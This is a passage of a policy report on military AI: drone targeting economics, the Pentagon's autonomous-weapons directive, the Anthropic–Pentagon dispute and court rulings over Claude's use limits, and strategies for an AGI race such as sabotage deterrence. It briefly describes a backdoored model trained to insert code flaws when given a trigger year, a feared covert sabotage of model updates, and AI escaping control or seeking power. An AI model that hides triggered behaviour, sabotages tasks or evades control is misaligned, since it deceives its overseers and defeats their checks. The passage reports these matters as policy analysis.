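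Ukraine's experience only partly supports this trade. The head of a Ukrainian manufacturers' association told CSIS that small drones work with artillery, wearing down the defences around an important target before the guns destroy it. FPV drones also reach only about 30 kilometres past the front line, while the Taiwan Strait is roughly 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so a war there would require larger and more expensive machines.

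Giving up missiles in favour of cheap drones could be a mistake against an enemy with good air defences, even though cheap drones have worked well in Ukraine. In an invented example, a $50,000 long-range drone hits 75% of the time, a $2 million missile hits 90% of the time, and ten drone hits do as much damage as one missile hit. That damage costs about $670,000 with drones and $2.2 million with missiles. If the enemy shoots down four out of five drones but few missiles, the cost with drones rises to $3.3 million.

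### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers armed systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, including those that people operate remotely, as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets out. Cyber tools and unarmed drones are exempt. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, explains its three categories, which depend on what the operator does:

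- An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it.
- A human-supervised weapon does the same, but an operator can monitor the attack and stop it.
- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or groups of targets that a person has selected.

An FPV drone with last-mile targeting is semi-autonomous because the pilot chooses the target. The Hornet is harder to classify because Janes describes its software as able to detect, track and attack targets autonomously. Its category depends on whether a person selects the target first. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that some weapons are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine. Commanders could make such a weapon autonomous by changing an order, without modifying the weapon itself.

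The directive bans none of these weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean deciding when and where to use a weapon without approving each shot. A Pentagon official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human "has always been in the loop". But the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the policy, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted when the 2012 version was in force. The Congressional Research Service says the current version does not require a person to control the weapon manually.

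The main safeguard is review by senior officials. Unless an exemption applies, three must approve a system before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. Testers must check that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts, and that it stays within the limits of time and place its commander intended. If it can't stay within them, it must end the attack or request an operator's input. The Pentagon has repeatedly declined to say which weapons have gone through the process (DefenseScoop, 2023).

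Testers also have to retest a system if machine learning changes how it operates. This could conflict with Hegseth's plan for rapid redesign. Ukrainian developers continually update their recognition models as Russian forces change their camouflage, and a team that did this every week would have to retest its model each time.

Trump's June directive required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and to review it every year after that. The policy had never before had a fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach. The update was still pending in late July, and there appears to have been no public announcement of its release since. Hegseth must tell the congressional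 defence committees about any change within 30 days, but they need not publish what he sends them, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the policy has changed.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine veteran, objected to the hurry. In a June letter to Hegseth, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also suggested that an enemy might provoke such an accident so that an allied government would close its bases or airspace to American forces.

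Some senators want to put the safeguards into law. The Senate committee's draft would require a way to intervene, records of how a weapon chose its targets, and a central database of failures and near misses. It would also bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang considers final passage uncertain. She also notes that the Pentagon asked to cut its operational testing office's budget by two-thirds, even though that office would have to check the weapons under the Senate draft.

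The definitions also matter outside the Pentagon, to suppliers such as Anthropic, which refuses to let its models run fully autonomous weapons, and to the governments that agreed in November to start developing international rules.

### Misidentification and accidental escalation

Guidance software can lose a target even after a person has chosen it. The Institute for the Study of War describes a Russian Lancet drone that turned away from an armoured vehicle and headed for a pile of debris. A mistake like that wastes a drone, but if the software also selects the target, a mistake can kill people whom nobody chose to attack.

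How often a drone mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one depends on the mix of traffic as well as the software. Suppose a model correctly flags 95% of military trucks and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. On a road near the front with 90 military trucks and 10 civilian ones, more than 99% of the vehicles it flags will be military. On a highway far behind the front with 10 military trucks and 990 civilian ones, it will flag about 9 military trucks and 20 civilian ones, so about two-thirds of the vehicles it flags will be civilian. The Hornet can fly more than 200 kilometres, far enough to reach areas where most traffic may well be civilian.

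The US government has argued that automated targeting can reduce civilian casualties because it is more accurate. This is plausible when the alternative is a tired soldier or an unguided shell, but less so when it is a pilot who can look at the screen and call off the attack.

Even a supervised weapon can misidentify a target. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the Pentagon's 2012 directive listed jamming, decoys, software errors and cyberattacks among the possible causes of "unintended engagements".

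The same kind of mistake between two rivals in a crisis could start a war. Even a very low error rate may not prevent this if many machines are in use. If 1,000 armed drones each fly one patrol a day over a disputed strait, and each flight has a one-in-a-million chance of an unintended attack, the chance of at least one such attack within a year is 31% (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵). The war in Ukraine provides little evidence about this danger because the two sides are already fighting.

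Uncrewed machines can also make a crisis easier to contain. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have decided differently if a pilot had died. This argument applies only when a drone is attacked, not when a drone mistakenly attacks a crewed ship. Limits on where drones may fire would reduce the risk of such mistakes and have few drawbacks in peacetime.

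### Countermeasures and copying

As jamming becomes less effective, defenders turn to nets, guns, smoke, decoys and interceptor drones. The US military is also trying to obtain such defences faster. In November Hegseth reissued guidance to shorten the approval process for counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). If new defences cut the hit rate of a $570 guided drone from 75% to 30%, its cost per hit rises from $760 to $1,900. The attacker still does better than with the unguided drones in the earlier example, but a government that ordered years' worth of a single design because it expected a 75% hit rate would get far fewer hits than it planned for.

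An enemy can also copy the technology quickly, because drone guidance does not need frontier models. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukrainian forces use models with millions of parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. These models are roughly 1,000 times smaller than the smallest language models. They run on chips about 14 times less powerful than the Nvidia H200, a high-end AI processor. The paper argues that controls on the most advanced chips therefore do little to stop this kind of weapon. It also describes a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

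Ukrainian developers encrypt their software to slow copying, since Russia can reproduce the hardware within weeks. Russian engineers can still write their own software. In June 2024, Russian developers first presented the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target its operator has chosen. They announced serial production eleven months later.

A lead in drones depends more on how fast a country can build and redesign them than on any one invention. China is well placed to compete because it makes many of the parts. Its ban on selling key drone components to Ukraine helped push Ukrainian companies to make more of their own.

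## A supplier's refusal: Anthropic and the Pentagon

A military can also fall out with a supplier in its own country. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep out suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. By early December Anthropic had won in one court and lost in another, and the Pentagon had spent months replacing Claude with competitors' models.

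### The two limits

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

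These limits were only written terms, since Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it. At first, the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

### "Any lawful use"

In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for its whole staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In his January strategy memorandum, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

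Under such a clause, the law is the only limit, and the Pentagon's lawyers are the first to decide what the law allows. No American statute bans autonomous weapons. The main safeguard, Directive 3000.09, is the Pentagon's own policy, which it can revise. If officials approved an autonomous weapon that relied on Claude, Anthropic would have no say.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he threatened either to label the company a supply chain risk, treating Claude as a danger to national security, or to treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply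 it without the limits.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said the order, read literally, was "effectively a death sentence", because Amazon and Google, which provide much of Anthropic's computing power, are themselves defence contractors.

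Hegseth also told Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The war with Iran began the next day, and military planners used Claude in it. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new contract.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's best argument is that the president should decide how the military uses AI, because voters can remove a president who misuses the military but cannot remove Amodei. MeriTalk reported that after a court ruling in April, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". If every supplier could set its own limits, a commander using software from five companies would have to follow five sets of private rules, each with terms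 as vague as "mass surveillance".

Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. This raised a practical worry too, because a crew under attack can't wait for such a call. He also reported that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with another software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the limits themselves.

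The Pentagon's third fear was that Anthropic would tamper with Claude. In March Michael told the court that the company might shut the model off or change it during an operation. Anthropic provided evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. A week later Michael had dropped his claim, and the government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version to fail at tasks the company disapproved of.

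The revised argument is harder to dismiss, because a buyer's tests might miss behaviour that a model shows only under certain conditions. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers trained a model to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But this is a reason to be wary of every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its remaining argument was that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

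Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defends the Pentagon on grounds other than sabotage. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty whenever it reserves control over lawful military uses of a system the military depends on. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker one for applying a label that Congress designed to protect against sabotage.

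### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing the military. Truck manufacturers similarly state how much weight their trucks can carry. If a model decides correctly 99% of the time, it makes ten mistakes in 1,000 decisions. A human reviewer who catches 80% of those mistakes reduces the number that go through from ten to two.

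Amodei argued that AI enables surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, has bought phone-location data without a warrant. "Any lawful use" would not rule out using a model to search the records of everyone in such data, which many people would call mass surveillance.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD. If that was true, Anthropic's limits would have barely restricted the Pentagon at the time, and dropping them would have changed little for Anthropic. The dispute was mainly about what the military might want later.

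Anthropic's reliability argument will weaken as models improve. Its surveillance argument may last longer, but accepting it means relying on a company to fill a gap that Congress has left open. Amodei did not dispute that the military could switch suppliers, and he repeatedly offered to help it do so.

### The rulings

The Pentagon had used two different laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts:

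| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which Congress passed after a 2010 report on threats to military networks | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | Blocked on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |
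| Early December | Blocked | In force; request for a rehearing apparently still pending |

Judge Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond first. Under the older law, the risk is that "an adversary may sabotage" a system. Lin read this as covering hidden attacks, not a company openly insisting on its contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the four-page assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

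Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit deferred much more to the government. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

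The two rulings are compatible because they concern different laws, but the judges viewed the same events very differently. Lin asked whether officials really believed that Anthropic was a saboteur, and Michael's friendly email of 4 March is strong evidence that they did not. The D.C. Circuit majority asked whether a cautious official could reasonably worry about a supplier that disapproved of some of its customer's plans. The government can meet that test much more easily, and many suppliers could be judged a risk under it. In *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out another oddity, that the government had not designated any Chinese AI company a supply chain risk at the time.

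On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company warned that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026) reports that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and said the decision would "threaten all defense contractors". Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for basing key parts of its ruling on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

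The full court had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks it probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Morse's forecast therefore rests on a small number of cases.

For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude, and its contractors may not use Claude in Pentagon work. The contractors may still use Claude for other customers, and other federal agencies may use it.

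### What the other companies agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The excerpts it published allow use for "all lawful purposes" and bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a promise that the Pentagon would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a message to his staff.

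The weapons clause mostly repeats rules that already bind the military. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it was signed, so the Pentagon could not loosen the clause by changing its policy. If that is right, the clause adds some protection, but less than Anthropic wanted, because the existing directive permits autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved.

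According to press reports, Elon Musk's company xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work in February, and Google agreed to "any lawful government purpose" in April. Google's contract reportedly states that its AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives the company no right to veto lawful operations. None of the three appears to have published its full contract, so outsiders cannot tell how well the promises would hold up in a dispute.

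In early March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, a period that ended at the start of September. In June it was testing models from all three companies as replacements (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On 11 September officials still expected to need until October to move all their classified AI work off Anthropic (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). There appears to be no public confirmation that they finished on time.

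### Memorandum 11 and dependence on suppliers

In June, Trump signed Memorandum 11, which deals with the Pentagon's fears through contracts. It requires that no supplier be able to disable or alter an AI system without the government's approval, and it lets agencies end a contract because of a supplier's pattern of conduct.

The ban on disabling systems would have changed little in this case, because Anthropic already had no way to switch Claude off. The ban on unapproved changes addresses the fear of a tampered update, although the Pentagon and its cloud providers were already testing each new version of Claude before using it. Lin complained that Hegseth never seriously considered measures less drastic than the designation. Memorandum 11 suggests that a contract term backed by testing was one such measure.

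Applying the rule about a pattern of conduct to a company that repeatedly missed deadlines or hid faults would be uncontroversial. If agencies also applied it to a company that repeatedly objected to military uses, suppliers would have a financial reason to keep quiet about weaknesses that only they know about.

A contract can protect the government's access to the model it already has, but does little to secure the next one. An old copy of Claude will keep working for years, but rivals may have something better within months. The government might use the Defense Production Act to force a company to deliver a product, but it is much less certain that it could make reluctant researchers do good work. Buying from several companies is the more practical protection, and the Pentagon had agreements with eight by May.

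### What the refusal changed

Anthropic's refusal delayed and inconvenienced the Pentagon, but there is little sign that it prevented the military from doing anything. The Pentagon kept Claude through the first weeks of the Iran war, when it needed the model most, and had arranged other suppliers before it had to stop using it. The government also wanted Anthropic's newest model enough to negotiate for it during the lawsuits, and the NSA used Mythos despite the designation.

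No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has used any company's model for either purpose Anthropic refused. The refusal may therefore have prevented nothing, or the uses may not have been practical yet. But the refusal did draw attention to the two limits, which probably helps explain why OpenAI strengthened its wording on surveillance.

One company's refusal is unlikely to stop a state that has several capable suppliers. If three rivals each have an even chance of accepting a use, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is seven in eight. In practice, Anthropic's rivals had also just watched the government try to cut it off from much of its business. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The eight agreements announced in May suggest that the dispute did not deter companies from military work, though it may have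 made them less willing to set conditions.

A supplier has more influence when its model is well ahead and hard to replace. On the timetable officials gave in September, moving classified work off Claude would take the Pentagon about seven months, roughly as long as a lead in models tends to last. Cyber Command's plan to build systems in which operators can swap models would make switching considerably faster, so a supplier's refusal would cause less delay.

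A law against the two uses would bind every supplier and still apply after the Pentagon changed models. It would also answer the Pentagon's best objection, because elected legislators would have set the limits. The Senate committee's draft on autonomous weapons would do part of this by requiring a way for people to intervene, but it had not become law by early December.

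## Slowing development when a rival may not

Anthropic refused two military uses of Claude but kept building stronger models. Slowing development is a harder proposal than refusing particular uses, because a state that slows down may give its rival time to catch up or pull ahead. Whether to slow down matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent people, and for superintelligence, which would be far more capable than AGI.

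*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect AGI within ten years. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

### RAND's five security problems

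In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million top programmers. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, lists what AGI might bring:

- **A wonder weapon**, a sudden capability that gives whoever has it first a decisive advantage. His example is a "splendid first cyber strike" that exploits flaws throughout an enemy's defences.
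- **A shift in the balance of power** as militaries adopt AGI widely, for example between forces that hide and forces that search for them.
- **Dangerous weapons in amateur hands**, because AGI could explain each step of making them.
- **AI that acts on its own**, perhaps after breaking out of the computers that are supposed to contain it.
- **Instability**, because the race to build AGI could itself start a war.

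The main reason to hurry is that AGI could give a country a decisive weapon. But a government that rushes to get one makes instability worse. AI could also escape human control or help amateurs build weapons, and these risks are reasons for care whichever country builds AGI.

It is doubtful that a wonder weapon is possible. The cyber tests of 2026 showed nothing close to a disabling strike on a country. Rendall and colleagues note that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect submarines and missiles even against superintelligence, while others think spies would soon copy any breakthrough. Rendall and colleagues add that a state could still attack early in a crisis because it wrongly feared such a weapon.

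### A game between two countries

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the race as a single choice by each of two countries between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into managing risk. In the model, one country is certain to build AGI first. The winner receives *A* and the loser *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because catastrophe becomes more likely.

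A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain exceeds *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer that neither accelerated. If *c* exceeds the gain, they are in a coordination game, in which each does best by matching the other.

Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 30%, so the gain from accelerating alone is 12. The table shows one country's expected payoff for a low cost and a high one:

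| Own pace | Rival's pace | Payoff if *c* = 8 | Payoff if *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 70 | 70 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 74 | 62 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 50 | 38 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 62 | 50 |

Even when the harm from a catastrophe is assumed to be high, a country that expects its rival to accelerate gets a payoff of 50 by racing and 38 by holding back. Fear of catastrophe is therefore not enough to stop a race. Each side also needs evidence that the other is holding back.

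In a longer version of the game, the countries choose again each round until one of them builds AGI. Cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the rewards of steady development in the meantime matter more and retaliation against a country that cheats lasts longer. Cooperation should therefore get harder as AGI approaches, which is a reason to negotiate early.

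In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that the United States and China would sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding wonder weapons or pre-emptive strikes to his model increases instability, while adding a growing shared danger can make cooperation possible. Both RAND papers derive their results from assumed payoffs and don't measure what leaders in Washington or Beijing believe.

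### A rule for one government

A government can also set out the choice from its own side. Let *q* be the chance that the rival accelerates anyway, *L* the loss from falling behind, *G* the gain from leading alone, *r* the added chance of catastrophe from the government's own acceleration, and *C* the cost of that catastrophe. Accelerating pays if

*qL* + (1 − *q*)*G* > *rC*

The left side is the expected benefit of accelerating, which avoids *L* if the rival races and wins *G* if it does not. As an illustration only, suppose that *q* = 0.8, *L* = 20, *G* = 10 and *C* = 1,000, which makes a catastrophe 50 times as bad as falling behind. The left side is then 16 + 2 = 18, so the break-even value of *r* is 1.8%. If acceleration adds more than that to the chance of catastrophe, the government should hold back.

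Suppose both countries agree to slow down and each can check on the other. The chance that the rival accelerates, *q*, falls to 0.1. *G* falls to 2, because the rival would notice a breach and respond before the cheating country got far ahead. The left side is now 3.8 and the break-even *r* is 0.38%. If only *q* fell and *G* stayed at 10, the break-even *r* would be 1.1%, because a government that trusted its rival to hold back would be tempted to take the lead alone.

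The rule assumes the rival's decision is fixed, but the rival may be reacting to what it sees. If the rival would race with 80% probability against a racing opponent but only 30% against a cautious one, acceleration is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 8, and the break-even falls from 1.8% to 0.8%.

It also leaves out the danger that the rival creates. Abraham and colleagues assume that one accelerating country is enough to produce the whole risk, so a government's own acceleration adds danger only when the rival holds back. That happens 20% of the time in the first example, which raises the break-even to 9% (18 ÷ 200). With verification, it is still only 0.42% (3.8 ÷ 900). The argument that "they will do it anyway" is therefore strong when there is no agreement, which is also why an agreement that works is so valuable.

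Other omissions are harder to quantify. Governments can slow down by degrees. More than two countries and several companies are involved, and a latecomer may gain by copying the leader. Delay would postpone the medical and economic benefits of AI, and a race could lead to war before anyone builds AGI.

### Testing the Pentagon's judgment

In January, Hegseth judged delay to be the greater risk, which amounts to claiming that the left side of the rule is larger. He gave no estimate for any of the five quantities.

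He was writing mainly about adopting models, and on that he may often be right. For an office tool, *L* might be 1, *G* 0.5 and *C* 5, which puts the break-even at 18%. The Pentagon should then deploy the tool early unless haste makes a serious failure much more likely.

Building AGI is different. The median expert in the 2023 survey gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. From that baseline, a break-even of 1.8 percentage points means that the government should hold back if acceleration would raise the danger by more than about a third, or by more than about 8% with verification. Nobody knows how much racing would raise the danger, but an 8% increase would not be surprising if companies skipped safety tests to keep up.

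The answer depends most on *L* and *G*. If a lead in models lasts only months and the ability to use them matters more, *L* might be 5 and *G* 2, which gives a break-even of 0.44% even without verification. A planner who believes in a wonder weapon might set *L* at 500 and *G* at 250, and would then race unless doing so added more than 45 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Hegseth's judgment is therefore reasonable for ordinary software, but for AGI he would have to argue that losing the race would be close to a national catastrophe, and he did not.

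### Checking whether a rival has slowed

Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips, satellite images could reveal new data centres, and chips could record the work they do. It would be harder to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary customer use, and better algorithms would let a violator train a model with fewer chips. Measurements of an AI's abilities are also imprecise, as Rendall and colleagues point out.

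Imperfect checks can still be useful. Suppose American officials think there is an 80% chance that China is racing, and that an inspection would detect a racing country 90% of the time and wrongly flag an honest one 5% of the time. If the inspection finds nothing, their estimate should fall to about 30%, and a second clean inspection should lower it to about 4%. The 4% figure assumes the inspections are independent, which is doubtful because whatever hid a project from the first would probably hide it from the second.

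Verification would also have to work in both directions. China would want to check American data centres, including some that do secret military work, which the Pentagon would be reluctant to open. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help monitor arms-control agreements, but each side would then have to trust the AI.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Several writers have looked for ways to make the race less dangerous without such an agreement. The best-known proposal is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang. They expect states to sabotage any rival that makes a bid for sole control of superintelligence, first by secretly degrading its training runs and if necessary by attacking its data centres, and they argue that this threat would deter states from trying.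 They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and they think it already describes relations between the great powers.

A credible threat of sabotage would shrink *G* in the rule, because the leader could not keep its lead. Such a threat is attractive mainly because it requires no trust and no inspectors inside the rival's data centres.

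The critics doubt that the threat is credible. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr sums up their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also see no obvious point at which to attack, and they think intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, in what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

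Even good intelligence would produce false alarms. If analysts wrongly conclude in 1% of months that the rival is about to break away, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is 45% (1 − 0.99⁶⁰).

Mazarr also thinks the nuclear comparison is backwards, because nuclear deterrence worked when neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that MAIM would probably be temporary, because hardware and algorithms keep improving. They also worry that states would build AI that strongly favours its owner and polices rivals, and that this could make such AI more likely to seek power for itself.

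These objections are strongest against missile strikes on data centres. Covert cyber sabotage is more plausible because models have become so good at breaking into networks, but a secret attack that only delays a rival may not deter it.

### Riding out the transition

In a second RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) accept that the race may continue. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop counters to an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Their priority is to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and they do not aim to win the race or slow it.

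Mazarr's own plan is similar. He would disperse, conceal and harden AI facilities, improve intelligence about Chinese progress, keep American AI from falling decisively behind, and have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. If AI progress turns out to be sudden, much of the argument for his plan fails.

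Resilience may also help a country to compete. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects accidents with AI to become routine and argues that the winner will be whoever keeps the most benefit after subtracting the losses they cause. Suppose that one country adopts advanced AI now, gains 100 a year and loses 40 a year to accidents. Another starts two years later, gains the same and loses only 20. Eight years after the first country started, the second will have the same total net benefit, and it will have more from then on.

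In the rule, resilience lowers *L*, and it also lowers *C* for any disaster that a society can survive. But it does little about AI that escapes human control altogether, the danger that Rendall and colleagues consider new and most in need of attention. Hardened data centres would also weaken MAIM, which relies on the threat of sabotage, by making a reckless project harder to sabotage.

### Promising not to use the advantage

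*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) proposes that the United States try to convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. This would restrain how the United States uses AI without changing the pace of development. The aim is to keep a frightened rival from attacking before the United States gains that ability.

They describe two kinds of commitment. Costly signals involve a loss for the state, either when it makes a promise or if it breaks one. For example, a president who publicly promises to respect other countries' sovereignty would lose credibility by breaking his word. Foreclosure guarantees would make the threatening action very difficult or impossible. The options they give include writing respect for sovereignty into the rules that shape a model's behaviour, building hardware that keeps AI from having certain capabilities,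 and changing who may authorise its use.

Patell and Guest identify two problems with such promises. A country with overwhelming power might no longer care about its reputation, so reputational damage that seems serious today may not deter it from breaking its word. Leaders also change, and so do their aims once they have that much power. Patell and Guest concede that their measures would probably not be enough if a rival were certain that the United States was about to gain an overwhelming advantage and wanted to use it.

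Real rivals are less certain than that. Suppose that Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it, and a 40% chance that it would then use it to destroy their government. The combined chance of their government being destroyed this way is 10%. Measures that halve the 40% figure would cut the combined chance to 5%, which might be enough to prevent a war.

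Hendrycks and Adam Khoja object that states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Recent American policy makes trust harder still. A model that refused to threaten another country's sovereignty would restrict its users more than the written limits that Hegseth fought Anthropic to remove. But the measures cost little compared with a war, and the United States could combine most of them with greater resilience.

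### The companies and antitrust law

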